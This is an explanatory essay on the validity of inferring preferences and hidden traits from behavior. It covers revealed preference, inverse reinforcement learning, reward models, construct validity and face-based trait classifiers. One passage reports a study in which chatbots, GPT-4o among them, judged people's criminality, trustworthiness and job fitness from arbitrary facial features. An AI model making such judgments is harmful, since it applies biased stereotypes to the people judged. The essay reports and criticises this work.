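# The validity of inferring hidden preferences from behavior

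## What does it mean to infer a preference from behavior?

In this literature, a preference is a person's ranking of options, such as tea above coffee or a short commute above a large garden. Observers can't see the ranking, so they infer it from the person's choices by assuming how rankings produce choices and calculating a ranking that would fit. Economists have done this since the 1930s, mostly with records of what people buy. Machine-learning researchers took it up around 2000 and now apply it to car journeys, demonstrations by skilled pilots, and people's choices between two chatbot answers.

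People in different fields infer preferences from behavior. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, mentions labor economists who watch workers choose between job offers, health economists who want to know how physicians trade risk against benefit, and engineers who want a machine to fly a helicopter as an expert would. They use much of the same mathematics but for different purposes, so an inference good enough for the engineer may not be good enough for the health economist.

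### Samuelson's consistency test

Until about 1900, most economists explained choice by assuming that people prefer whatever gives them more pleasure. Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure pleasure accurately and that economists should make do with rankings, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006). In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson argued that economists had stopped claiming to know utility by introspection but still relied on assumptions about which baskets of goods a consumer finds equally good, which introspection does not supply either. Samuelson proposed starting from choices alone, "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis". Economists continued to use this method, but most did not follow Samuelson in defining preference as choice. Hausman (2011), in *Revealed-Preference Theory*, argues that they cannot define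 it this way, because choices also depend on beliefs.

In the revealed preference method, a consumer who buys one basket when another was affordable reveals a preference for the basket bought. Samuelson added a consistency condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference, which says that a consumer who reveals a preference for one basket over another should not reveal the opposite on some other occasion (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019, *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*).

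Suppose a shopper buys only apples and bread. One week an apple costs $1 and a loaf $2, and the shopper spends $7 on one apple and three loaves. The shopper could have afforded three apples and one loaf, which would have cost $5. The next week the prices are reversed, so the first basket costs $5, but the shopper spends $7 on three apples and one loaf. The shopper has now chosen each basket over the other when both were affordable, which violates the axiom. Buying the apple-heavy basket when apples were cheap and the bread-heavy basket when bread was cheap would not have violated it, because each time the other basket would have cost more than the shopper spent.

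Longer records need a stronger test, since a shopper can go round in a circle (A over B, B over C, C over A) without contradicting any single pair. Hendrik Houthakker ruled out such circles in 1950, and in 1967 Sydney Afriat worked out what a finite list of purchases can establish. In the version that Echenique (2019), in *New developments in revealed preference theory*, gives, a list fits some stable ranking exactly when one can find, for every purchase t, a utility number U(t) and a positive number λ(t) such that, for every other purchase s,

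U(s) − U(t) ≤ λ(t) × (cost of basket s at the prices of t − cost of basket t at the prices of t).

Here λ(t) is the utility of an extra dollar at time t. For the inconsistent shopper, the first week gives U(apples) − U(bread) ≤ λ × (5 − 7), so the apple-heavy basket must have lower utility. The second week gives the same inequality with the baskets swapped, so no pair of utilities satisfies both.

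Afriat's theorem also implies a limit on what purchases can reveal about tastes. If a shopper could always improve a basket by some small change, and their purchases fit any utility function, then the purchases also fit one that always rises with quantity and has diminishing returns. Ordinary shopping data therefore cannot show that a person's tastes lack this shape. An economist who writes down a smooth, well-behaved utility function has measured some of its features and chosen others for convenience.

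### Inverse reinforcement learning

Samuelson's shopper makes separate purchases, but many choices come in sequences, where each choice changes what the person can do later. A driver crossing a city makes choices of this kind. Researchers model them with a framework called a Markov decision process. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes its parts.

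- A state is the situation at one moment: the junction, the hour, the traffic.
- An action is something the driver can do there, such as turning left.
- Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after each action, for instance a one-in-five chance of meeting a jam on the ring road.
- The reward function gives a number to each action in each state. It stands for what the driver wants, so lost minutes might lower it and scenery might raise it.
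- The discount factor, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that lie further off. At 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of the same reward now.
- A policy gives the probability with which the driver takes each action in each state.

The driver aims to maximize the expected value of r(now) + β r(next step) + β² r(the step after) + …, where r is the reward function and β is the discount factor.

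The forward problem is to find the policy that earns the most reward under a known reward function. Chess has a simple reward function of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, and a program that plays against itself for long enough comes to beat every human. For cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, nobody knows what numbers to write down. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the reverse problem, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which is to extract the reward function from observed, optimal behavior. They wanted to let machines learn skills from experts and to find out what natural systems are optimizing. Two of their three algorithms start from the complete policy, and the third starts from a limited number of observed trajectories, which is more realistic. They also had to deal with the fact that many reward functions fit the same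 policy, which Russell had pointed out in 1998 (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021).

### From values to probabilities

A driver who maximized perfectly would, ties aside, do the same thing every time the same situation came up. People vary. To get from their behavior back to a reward function, a researcher therefore needs a behavioral model, an assumption about how wants produce actions. The usual one is the softmax rule:

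probability of an option = exp(value of that option) ÷ sum of exp(value) over all the options,

where an option's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what it leads to. Suppose someone values tea at 1 and coffee at 0. Then exp(1) is about 2.718 and exp(0) is 1, so the person orders tea 2.718 ÷ 3.718 of the time, or about 73%, and coffee about 27%. With tea at 2, the share of tea rises to 88%.

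The rule can also be used to infer values from choices. If someone orders tea 73% of the time and coffee 27%, the gap between the two values is ln(0.73 ÷ 0.27), or about 1. Only the gap can be inferred, because any two values that differ by 1, such as 101 and 100, would produce the same orders. The size of the gap also depends on how much randomness the rule assumes. With twice as much, a gap of 2 would also give 73%.

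AI developers train networks called reward models to score outputs as people would. These models apply the same softmax rule to pairs of answers. The network scores each answer, and the softmax of the two scores gives the predicted probability that a human rater picks each one. The developer adjusts the network to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer then trains an AI system to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Any errors in softmax as a model of how people choose therefore affect the scores used to train the system.

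Softmax also fits more than one account of how people choose. Economists who use dynamic discrete choice models assume that a person always takes the best option, but that temporary factors the researcher can't see, such as a sore throat or a cold morning, change the options' values from day to day. Maximum-entropy IRL instead models a person who gets extra reward for keeping choices spread out. Kang proves that, with matched settings, both accounts give the same choice probabilities in every state, so no amount of observed behavior can distinguish them.

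### Four uses of an inferred preference

Someone might say that a commuter who took the bus on 46 of the last 50 working days "prefers the bus". That statement can be used for four different purposes.

A statement about what someone prefers can be a summary of their past choices, in which case it is wrong only if the choices were miscounted. Some economists deliberately stop at this summary, as do engineers who practice imitation learning, in which a program copies the link between situations and actions. Rawat and Rust point out that neither group has to assume that the person is maximizing anything.

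An inferred preference can predict choices in the same setting. For example, the commuter will probably take the bus next Monday if the fare and timetable are the same. Such a prediction also assumes that nothing else relevant changes. A reward function can be useful for prediction even if it is the wrong one. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that their algorithm produces a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert's, as measured by the expert's unknown reward function, even though the algorithm may never recover that function. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, accept a false account of the demonstrator's intentions if it helps with imitation, but not if the aim is to understand the person.

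Counterfactual prediction is harder. The count of 46 days can't help us predict what the commuter would do if the fare doubled or a tram line opened unless we have some idea of why the commuter takes the bus. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The rate has varied so little that past records could not show how Danes would respond to a lower one. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences under the high tax and then simulated the market under other rates. In the simulation, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on gasoline left most citizens better off, raised more revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions. Rawat and Rust compare such simulations to crash tests. The comparison is a little generous, because a crash test wrecks an actual car, while the Danish result holds only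 if people would choose according to the same preferences under the new tax.

Last, somebody can act on the commuter's behalf, for instance by buying an annual bus pass. The largest published application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of is an example. Google Maps researchers fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and used it to recommend routes, with a reported 16–24% improvement in route quality. Stuart Russell has made the far more ambitious proposal that AI systems use IRL to learn human values, which Owain Evans and a co-author discussed in an essay on the method's weaknesses. Acting on someone's behalf requires more than accurate prediction. A program might correctly predict that a smoker who is trying to quit will buy cigarettes on Friday, but the smoker might be furious if it ordered them.

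### Is the score a measure of the thing?

Psychologists faced this problem with tests, and their terms apply here too. A construct is the unobserved quantity that a measure is said to capture, such as extraversion or a taste for risk. Reliability is how consistently repeated measurement gives the same result. It is necessary but proves little, since a bathroom scale that reads three kilograms too heavy every morning is perfectly reliable.

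Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct in its name. The term became standard with *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), which grew out of an American Psychological Association committee's attempt to specify what test makers should investigate before publishing a test. The committee distinguished four types of validity. Content validity concerns whether the questions cover the subject. Predictive and concurrent validity both rest on a criterion, which is an independent measure of the thing to be predicted. The investigator gives the test, obtains the criterion measure from the same people, and computes a correlation. A flying-aptitude test, for example, is judged by how well its takers later fly. The fourth type, construct validity, is needed for tests of things like anxiety, which have no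 such independent measure.

An inferred preference is closer to anxiety than to flying aptitude, which can be checked against how well someone flies. When researchers test a reward function on held-out choices, they run a criterion study with more choices as the criterion. This adequately supports predictions in the same setting, but it cannot directly confirm that the function captures what the person wants, because the records contain only situations and actions, not the reward.

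Cronbach and Meehl wanted investigators to spell out how a construct should relate to other constructs and to observable results, and then check whether those relations hold. Trochim notes in *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* that they gave no procedure for doing this. Campbell and Fiske (1959) supplied one in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. The investigator measures several traits by several methods each and tabulates all the correlations. Convergent validity means that different methods of measuring the same trait agree, and discriminant validity means that measures of different traits do not agree too closely. Suppose a researcher infers people's taste for risk from their choices between lotteries. The scores should correlate with the same people's insurance purchases and their answers to a risk questionnaire. If they correlate more strongly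 with scores on an arithmetic test, the lottery task is probably measuring skill with numbers, however reliable it is.

Machine-learning papers more often discuss identifiability, which is whether unlimited data would single out one answer, given the model's assumptions. Identifiability doesn't guarantee validity, though the two are easily confused. Under softmax, if someone chooses one of two options 73% of the time, the gap between their values must be 1. Suppose the options are two identical jars on a shelf, and a right-handed shopper takes the right-hand jar 73% of the time because it is nearer. The estimated gap is again 1, and more data would only make it more precise, but it reflects which jar is easier to reach, not which one the shopper likes more. Sometimes it also matters little that a quantity can't be identified. Softmax never fixes the absolute level of the values, but a researcher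 who only wants the ranking doesn't need it.

Even when a model predicts every choice share correctly, its estimated values can be interpreted in more than one way. Suppose an assistant offers to order tea every day for the tea drinker, whose estimated values are 1 for tea and 0 for coffee. If the drinker had reasons for choosing coffee on some days, as the economists' account holds, free choice is worth ln(e + 1), or about 1.31 a day on average, compared with 1 for constant tea, so the assistant does harm. Skalse and Abate describe most behavioral models in IRL as some form of noisy optimality, which can be read to mean that the coffee days were mistakes. If so, free choice is worth only 0.73 a day, and the assistant helps. The estimated gap between tea and coffee is 1 in both cases, and a longer record of orders would not show whether the assistant helps or harms the drinker.

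## How have systems that claim to read hidden traits gone wrong?

Researchers have trained machine-learning systems to infer sexual orientation, personality, politics and criminality from photographs of faces, and personality from what people write and like online. These systems have the same basic problem as methods that infer preferences, because researchers can't observe the trait and have to infer it from something visible. Several systems scored well, but their makers drew conclusions that the scores didn't support.

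Physiognomy, the practice of judging character from the face, goes back at least to ancient Mesopotamia. Andrews, Smart and Birhane argue in *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions* (2024) that machine learning has revived it. They object on moral grounds, because physiognomy helped to justify slavery and forced sterilization. They also object to the reasoning, because they found that researchers repeatedly treated an accurate classifier as evidence for a theory about faces and minds that they had not otherwise tested.

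### Three systems and their scores

In the best-known study, from 2017, Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski collected photographs of white Americans from dating profiles and Facebook and labeled them with people's own reports of their sexual orientation. They used an existing face-recognition network to turn each photograph into a list of numbers, then fitted a model to predict the label from those numbers. The model scored 81% for men and 71% for women from a single photograph, and 91% and 83% from five. People who judged the same photographs scored 61% and 54%.

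Leuner (2018), in *A Replication Study*, reports these percentages as areas under the curve (AUC). An AUC of 81% means that when the system compares a randomly chosen gay man with a randomly chosen straight man, it rates the gay man as more likely to be gay in 81% of such pairs, not that it classified 81 of every 100 men correctly. Guessing would get 50% of the pairs right.

In *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*, Wu and Zhang (2017) defended a system they had presented in November 2016 for telling criminals from non-criminals. They had trained it on ID photographs of 1,856 Chinese men aged 18 to 55, none with facial hair or scars, and their best network classified 89.51% of them correctly. Labeling every man a non-criminal would have been correct for 61% of them, because the set held 1,126 non-criminals and 730 criminals.

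Kachur and colleagues (2020) tried to predict personality from photographs. Volunteers uploaded photographs of themselves and filled in a questionnaire on the "Big Five" traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). The first version of the system used data from 12,447 people. *AI Personality Extraction from Faces* (Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues, 2025), which used an updated version, reports that the first version's scores correlated with the questionnaire results at between 0.14 and 0.36. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one measure that the other accounts for, so the photographs accounted for between 2% and 13% of the differences in how people described themselves.

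### 1. The label is taken for the trait

A network learns to predict whatever label the researcher supplies. In Wu and Zhang's data, the label "criminal" meant that the photograph came from the police. Of the 730 men with this label, 330 were wanted suspects, and a suspect may be innocent. Even a conviction depends partly on police and judges. If judges are more likely to convict men with rough-looking faces, a network can predict convictions from faces without detecting any tendency to commit crimes. Wu and Zhang conceded that treating convictions as the truth was a "serious oversight".

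Safra and colleagues (2020) trained an algorithm to imitate people's ratings of how trustworthy faces looked, applied it to European portraits from 1500 to 2000, and found that the ratings rose over time. They read this as a sign that people had come to trust each other more. Spanton and Guest (2022), in *Measuring Trustworthiness or Automating Physiognomy?*, object that looking trustworthy and trusting other people are different things. Psychologists can also edit a picture to make the same face look more trustworthy (Scientific American, *Can We Read a Person's Character from Facial Images?*), which doesn't change the sitter's character. The algorithm was also a poor measure of how trustworthy faces look, since its ratings of real faces correlated with human ratings at only 0.22.

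Emotion recognition systems are also named for something the camera doesn't record. A program may detect a smile correctly, but Spanton and Guest point out that people also smile when they are uncomfortable.

Systems that predict personality can be tested against people's descriptions of themselves or against strangers' ratings of them. *Inferred vs traditional personality assessment* (Novikov, Mararitsa and Nozdrachev, 2021), a review of 220 papers on predicting personality from digital records, notes that strangers tend to agree with each other about someone's personality but agree much less with the person's own account. Systems also tend to score higher when they predict strangers' ratings than when they predict people's own. A company could therefore advertise a high score for predicting "personality" when its system only predicts first impressions. *Knowing You at First Glance* (2026)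 avoids this confusion by saying that its system infers "apparent personality" from faces.

Chatbots will judge a face even without any label for the trait. *Popular AI models use arbitrary facial features to predict criminality* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which chatbots relied on such features to decide whether someone was trustworthy, competent or likely to commit crimes. GPT-4o gave consistent judgments even about the faces of other primates. It also associated some people's faces with murder and human trafficking, and favored other people for jobs and venture capital based on their faces. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much the same, usually with more bias. The chatbots presumably picked up stereotypes from their training data, and their consistency is not evidence that the stereotypes are true.

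To avoid this failure, researchers need an accurate name for what the system predicts and a second measurement of the trait. Wu and Zhang could have called their target "appears in police photographs", which would have discouraged most of the wilder interpretations. To say anything about criminality, they would also have needed a measure that doesn't depend on the courts, such as anonymous surveys of people's own offenses. A study of trustworthiness could have people play a game for real money and record who keeps their promises.

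### 2. A confound carries the accuracy

A confound is a difference between the groups that accompanies the trait, so a classifier can use it instead of the trait. Wu and Zhang's two sets of photographs came from different sources. They downloaded the non-criminals' photographs from the web, and organizations such as real estate companies and law firms had taken most of these for their own websites. The criminals' photographs were government ID portraits. The police had published some of them, and one city's police department supplied the rest under a confidentiality agreement.

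Critics suggested that Wu and Zhang's network, which classified men as criminals or non-criminals from photographs of their faces, was detecting smiles. A man who poses for his firm's website has a reason to look approachable, and even a faint smile widens the angle between the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. That angle was one of the measurements that best separated the two groups, and it was about a fifth smaller in the criminals. Wu and Zhang replied that their Chinese students and colleagues saw no smiles in the typical non-criminal faces, only faces that looked "somewhat more relaxed", which is close to conceding the point. They also admitted that they had no data on the men's social status, and they expected the network's score to drop if anyone controlled for it.

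Generated images can contain cues that let a classifier succeed without using the face. *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) used an image model to edit photographs so that people looked innocent or criminal, then tested how well a classifier could tell the two versions apart. The classifier scored about 97%, but the image model had added mugshot backgrounds and police booking placards to the "criminal" versions, which could explain the score on their own. The paper's main results are based on new images, made with a prompt that forbade such props.

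A network trained to predict Danish politicians' ideology from their faces relied partly on men's shirt collars. In *Using deep learning to predict ideology from facial photographs*, Rasmussen, Ludeke and Klemmensen (2023) trained the network on about 3,300 candidates in local elections to predict whether each belonged to a left-wing or right-wing party. They had cropped the pictures to the face and removed the color, because red and blue stand for left and right in Denmark. But heat maps, which mark the parts of an image that influence the network's answer, showed that collars affected its predictions for men. With collars visible, the network classified 65% of the men correctly. After a tighter crop, the figure was 61%, the same as for women.

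The remaining 61% accuracy is modestly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Rasmussen and colleagues then looked for facial features that might explain it. People whom the network placed on the right tended to look happier, with correlations of 0.17 for men and 0.15 for women, and the women also tended to be more attractive. Some of the signal may therefore come from how people chose to pose for campaign pictures. Other systems trained on human labels, including the reward models that developers use to train chatbots, have similar trouble with surface features.

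All the Danish photographs came from one broadcaster's collection, which removed many possible confounds. For similar control, Wu and Zhang would have needed the same type of government portrait for both groups, with the men matched on income and region.

### 3. Accuracy is taken as proof of a causal theory

Wang and Kosinski trained a second network to tell men from women and used its estimated probability that a face was female as a measure of femininity. By this measure, gay men's faces were more feminine than straight men's, and lesbians' faces were more masculine than straight women's. The outline of the face alone predicted orientation with an AUC of 75% for men and 63% for women. Wang and Kosinski argued that grooming was unlikely to explain this because the contour of a face is hard to alter. In a preprint, they concluded that the results gave "strong support" to prenatal hormone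 theory, which holds that hormone levels in the womb affect both the face and later sexual orientation.

Agüera y Arcas and co-authors offered a different explanation, which Leuner summarizes. In Wang and Kosinski's averaged faces, straight women seemed to wear more makeup than lesbians, glasses were rarer on the straight faces of both sexes, and straight men more often had visible facial hair. Camera angle can also make the chin look larger and the forehead smaller. To test how well such habits predict sexual orientation, the critics asked people about their grooming and lifestyle. Answers to eight yes-or-no questions predicted women's orientation with an AUC of 70%, almost the same as Wang and Kosinski's network achieved from one photograph.

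Bayes' rule gives the reason why accuracy settles so little here:

odds of theory over rival after the result = odds before × (probability of the result if the theory is true ÷ probability of the result if the rival is true).

Suppose an accurate classifier has a 0.9 probability if hormones explain the differences it detects, and the same probability if habits of grooming and posing explain them. Its accuracy then favors neither explanation. Higher accuracy would support the hormone explanation only if it were less likely with grooming and posing as the explanation than with hormones.

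Kachur and colleagues similarly described their results as pointing to a possible biological basis for the link between faces and personality, and mentioned that genes affect both. Andrews and colleagues object that this treated the model's accuracy as evidence about causes. Testing the hormone theory would require measuring hormone exposure, or at least photographing everyone from the same distance and angle, with a neutral expression and no makeup or glasses. If the classifier then did no better than chance, it could not have been using the structure of the face.

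These criticisms leave intact the weaker claim that such software threatens privacy. Kosinski has said that the purpose of the work was to warn gay people and policymakers about this threat. A hostile government could use accurate predictions of sexual orientation whether the software detected bone structure or eyeliner.

### 4. Performance drops when the population or conditions change

The threat does depend on how the system performs outside the study, where its flags are less often correct. Wu and Zhang calculated this for their own system to calm their critics. It flagged 89% of the criminals and 7% of the non-criminals, and they put the crime rate in China at 0.36%. Among 100,000 men, the system would therefore flag about 320 of the 360 criminals and about 6,975 of the 99,640 others. Only 4.4% of the men it flagged would be criminals. Criminals made up 39% of their set of photographs,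 so the system's accuracy on that set doesn't show how often its flags would be correct on a street or in an airport. Gelman and colleagues made the same objection to Wang and Kosinski's classifier, because gay people are also a minority.

Some systems predict personality from records of people's online behavior. Much of this work used data from myPersonality, a Facebook app through which millions of people took questionnaires and many donated their Facebook records. The predictions do correlate with self-reported traits. Novikov and colleagues put the credible upper limit for that correlation at between 0.42 and 0.48 across all types of digital records, whereas two different questionnaires for the same trait usually correlate at between 0.6 and 0.9. Novikov and colleagues were strict about which results they counted because a model can appear accurate by memorizing its training data, and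 only 44 of the 220 papers they reviewed reported using separate data for training, tuning and testing.

Models that infer traits from text tend to do worse on kinds of text they weren't trained on. One pair of researchers trained models on Facebook posts and on transcribed speech, then tested each model on the other kind of text. Accuracy was 0.60 in one case and 0.53 in the other, compared with 0.67 and 0.61 for the best models trained on the matching kind. Another team trained a model on forum posts that psychology students had rated for personality, then applied it to texts by people who had rated themselves. Its predictions were worse than guessing the average score for everyone. That test changed both the kind of text and the source of the ratings, so it can't show which caused the poor result.

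The accuracy of emotion recognition software depends on which expressions it is given. Rasmussen and colleagues used Microsoft's Face API to score the expressions of the politicians in their study, and it rated the faces as almost entirely happy (80%) or neutral (19%). An earlier validation had found the tool very good at recognizing those two expressions, less good at anger and surprise, and very poor at disgust and fear. The same software could therefore do well on campaign photographs but badly on recordings of frightened people.

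Andrews and colleagues describe an extreme case, a lie detector for online job interviews that achieved high accuracy on the four people in the study. That sample is too small to establish how well the system would work on anyone else.

Rasmussen and colleagues ran the network they had trained on local candidates, unchanged, on members of the Danish parliament. It correctly classified 61% of the women and 57% of the men. A study meant to support wider use would repeat this test on people who aren't politicians and report the share of false alarms at the true base rate.

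### 5. Rival explanations are never tested

Wu and Zhang tried to disprove their own result by randomly shuffling the labels "criminal" and "non-criminal" and retraining their classifiers. Accuracy fell to 48%, and they concluded that only a genuine difference between the two sets could explain the original score. That is correct, but the difference is between two sets of photographs, which came from different sources. If every non-criminal's picture had had a red border, the original classifier would have been nearly perfect, and shuffling the labels would still have brought accuracy down to about 50%. The test rules out memorized noise, but not the possibility that the classifiers were detecting the photographs' different origins.

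They also worried that different cameras might have left traces in the photos, so they added visual noise to cover them. The best network's accuracy fell from 89.51% to 76.88%. The drop is hard to interpret because noise hides parts of the face as well as traces of the camera.

Leuner's replication of Wang and Kosinski is more useful because it tested what the critics had proposed. Leuner collected 20,910 photographs from dating websites, without restricting race or country, and trained new models. The one based on a deep network scored 68% for men and 77% for women. Women were easier to classify than men, the reverse of the original result.

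Some of the critics' explanations fit Leuner's data poorly. Head angle did not correlate with sexual orientation, and the models could still predict orientation after controls for facial hair and glasses. Leuner also ran the models on portraits that the critics had taken of themselves, in which they changed their makeup, glasses, facial hair and camera angle to look more stereotypically gay or straight. The predictions stayed the same, though this test involved only a few people. Together, the results count against the idea that glasses and camera angle fully explain the predictions.

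Leuner then blurred the photographs so heavily that little remained except the main colors of the face and its immediate background. A model trained on these scored 63% for men and 72% for women. Much of the signal therefore survives without any detail of the nose or jaw. Skin tone, lighting, makeup and the choice of background could all contribute. The evidence does not settle how much is due to the shape of the face and how much to grooming, presentation and lifestyle, and Leuner leaves the question open.

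Many studies have linked the ratio of a face's width to its height with aggression and dominance in men, on the theory that a wide face evolved as a signal of strength. *A popular facial metric for predicting male aggression fails a major test* (Petrova, 2026) reports an analysis of nearly 2,000 faces in which the ratio did not meaningfully differ between men and women. Earlier studies had often left a simple alternative explanation untested by failing to adjust for body size, although weighing the participants would have been enough to check it. Larger people may have differently proportioned faces simply because they are larger.

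### Did the "Photo Big 5" measure personality?

In *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2026) used the updated version of Kachur's system to score the personalities of 96,000 MBA graduates from photographs, mostly from LinkedIn. They report that these scores, which they call the "Photo Big 5", predict school rank, pay, job changes and advancement about as well as race, attractiveness or educational background does.

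In their March 2025 draft, Guenzel and colleagues fitted an equation that predicted pay from the five personality scores, and used it to rank people by how "desirable" the personality inferred from their photograph was. In the first job after the MBA, the gap in predicted pay between the top and bottom fifths was 8.4% for men and 11.8% for women. Controls for race, age, attractiveness, business school and features of the photograph, such as blur and smiling, reduced the gaps to 4.3% and 4.7%. With the same controls, Black men earned 3.5% less than white men, and Black women 7.3% less than white women.

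The gaps compare the two ends of the ranking, which makes a weak relationship look strong. On their own, the five scores explained 0.1% of the variation in business school rank for men and 1.2% for women. Guenzel and colleagues reply that grades, test scores and school rank also explain little of people's careers, and that employers use them anyway. This is a reasonable defense of the statistics, but the researchers also chose the ranking's weights to fit the same pay data they used to measure the gap. Even random scores would therefore have produced some gap, and a larger one in a small sample. Among 217 women from top programs, the gap was 15.5%, although none of the five scores had a statistically significant relationship with pay.

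The researchers also didn't observe anyone's pay in the main sample. Revelio Labs, which supplied the LinkedIn data, estimated it from job title, employer, location, experience and seniority. The draft can therefore show that certain faces are more common in well-paid kinds of job, but not that one person earned more than another in the same job. "Predicts" is also a slightly odd word for the first job, because many of the photographs were probably taken after it had started, and a career can affect how people dress, age and pose. The average man was 30 when he finished his MBA and looked 34 in his photograph, according to an age-estimating program.

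Even if the relationship with careers is sound, it is a finding about personality only if the scores measure personality. Guenzel and colleagues give several reasons to think they do, starting with agreement with questionnaires. They compare Kachur's correlations of 0.14 to 0.36 with the correlations between people's self-ratings and ratings by peers such as co-workers, which range from 0.30 to 0.41. The two ranges barely overlap. The agreement also comes from Kachur's volunteers, because Guenzel and colleagues had no questionnaire results for the MBA graduates.

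The scores are also stable over time. For 273 people, scores from a second photograph, found in a business school directory and taken eight years earlier on average, matched the first set fairly well, with slopes between 0.57 and 0.69. This is evidence that the scores are reliable, but not that they measure a hidden trait, because physical features such as nose length are also stable over eight years.

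The scores do badly on Campbell and Fiske's test, which requires that measures of different traits not agree too closely. Among the men, extraversion scores predicted from photos correlated at 0.70 with predicted conscientiousness and at 0.74 with predicted openness. Both figures are about twice the best correlation between any photo score and the questionnaire score for the same trait. Novikov and colleagues report that correlations between different traits in questionnaires often exceed 0.2 and occasionally reach 0.3. They had already noticed in Kachur's data that predicted traits overlap more than self-reported ones. Predicted conscientiousness and openness also correlated at 0.64 in men but −0.31 in women. Kachur's team trained separate networks for each sex, so a difference between the networks seems a more likely explanation than a real difference between men and women.

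The stronger part of the defense is the pattern of results. In earlier questionnaire research, conscientious people did well in education and extraverts did somewhat worse, and the photo scores show the same pattern for school rank. The scores have little correlation with grades or test scores, so they are not just measuring academic ability. The 2026 version adds that people tend to work in occupations that value the traits inferred from their photos, and earn more when those traits fit the job. Cronbach and Meehl wanted this sort of evidence, that a measure relates to other things as the theory of the construct predicts. The evidence is not uniform, since in the draft conscientiousness inferred from photos went with faster pay growth for men and slower growth for women, but it is more than the other face-reading studies offer.

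Employers also see faces, and their reactions could affect who gets which job. Suppose that recruiters prefer sociable-looking people for sales jobs and serious-looking people for accounting, but looks are unrelated to behavior. Sociable-looking people would then end up in sales and do well there, and the Photo Big 5 would appear to show a match between personality and occupation. Guenzel and colleagues controlled for attractiveness but not for how extraverted or conscientious a face looks, and they say that how others perceive personality is outside the paper's scope. They mention genes, hormones and other people's reactions as possible links between face and personality, but leave other researchers to determine which matter.

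They do not recommend using the scores for hiring. They call inferring personality from faces statistical discrimination "in its most fundamental form", and point out that someone who worked to become more conscientious might get no credit for it, because their face would stay the same.

Two more sets of data would help considerably in determining whether the Photo Big 5 measures personality or how employers react to faces. A few thousand of the graduates could take a personality questionnaire, and strangers could rate how conscientious, extraverted and so on the same people look in their photographs. If the strangers' ratings accounted for the link between photo scores and careers and the questionnaire did not, the Photo Big 5 would be measuring employers' reactions. If the questionnaire accounted for the link, Guenzel and colleagues would have a much stronger claim to have measured personality.

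## Is a preference anything more than a pattern in a person's choices?

Guenzel and colleagues could be wrong about the graduates' personalities because a personality is distinct from a face. Some economists think that an inferred preference can't be wrong in this way. They take "the commuter prefers the bus" to mean only that the commuter takes the bus, or would take it, when the car is also available. There is then no separate state of mind for an observer to misjudge. Philosophers call this position behaviorism about preference. Mentalists hold instead that a preference is a state of mind that helps to cause choices, which makes the choices evidence for the preference, though sometimes misleading.

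### Economics without psychology

By the early 2000s, a growing number of economists were using psychological experiments and brain scans to test economic theories. *The Case for Mindless Economics* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2005) argued that such evidence can neither support nor refute an economic model. *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2016), which disagrees, attributes three claims to Gul and Pesendorfer. The first is that economists should test their theories only against people's choices. The second is that a theory's content is only what it implies about choices, so two theories with the same implications are the same theory. The third is that a theory should represent choices, ideally as if the person were maximizing something.

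The argument that economists don't need brain scans can be put as a dilemma. Suppose one economist thinks people save for retirement because they plan patiently, and another thinks they save because they distrust their own impulses. If the two theories predict different choices, economists can find out which is right by watching what people do, without scanning their brains. If the theories predict the same choices in every situation, an economist who only wants to know how people save has no reason to care which is right, and so has no use for a scan.

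Gul and Pesendorfer accepted that psychological research can be useful in economics and that economists commonly draw inspiration from it, as Noahpinion's *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (2015) points out. They objected to treating a psychological finding as a refutation of an economic model. The economist who reviewed their essay for Econlib (2006) accepted the logic, since a study of cats can't disprove a theorem about prime numbers, but thought that Gul and Pesendorfer came close to separating economics from psychology by definition.

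The dilemma works only if "every situation" includes situations that haven't happened yet. Two theories of saving might fit every choice people have made so far but predict different choices under a new pension law. Economists could wait to see which prediction is right, but a government deciding whether to pass the law would want to know beforehand, and economists might be able to find out from a psychological study.

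### Newer defenses of behaviorism

Clarke (2016), in *Preferences and Positivist Methodology in Economics*, rejects the rule that only choices can count as evidence, but keeps the idea that talk of preferences in economic models is shorthand for talk of choices. Suppose Eve would order lobster whenever it is on the menu, and steak whenever there is steak but no lobster. An economist who writes that Eve prefers lobster to steak, and steak to salad, means only that she would order in this way. The economist need not believe that Eve ranks dishes in her head, just as a physicist can use an equation for a frictionless slope without believing that the slope has no friction. Clarke wants to protect economists from misguided criticism. A psychologist who found that Eve never ranks dishes would not have shown that the model gets her orders wrong.

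Clarke's shorthand covers what Eve would order from every menu, including menus she will never see. An observer who has seen her order three dinners can easily be wrong about what she would order from other menus. So behaviorism removes the risk of error only if preferences are patterns in the choices people have actually made, and few of its defenders believe that.

*Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (Thoma, 2021) argues that economists do well to leave the mental causes of choice in a black box. People choose out of habit, impulse, obligation or careful calculation, and psychologists disagree about how these work. Researchers have also applied the same models of choice to rats and pigeons. A model that makes no claim about the mental causes of choice can cover all these cases.

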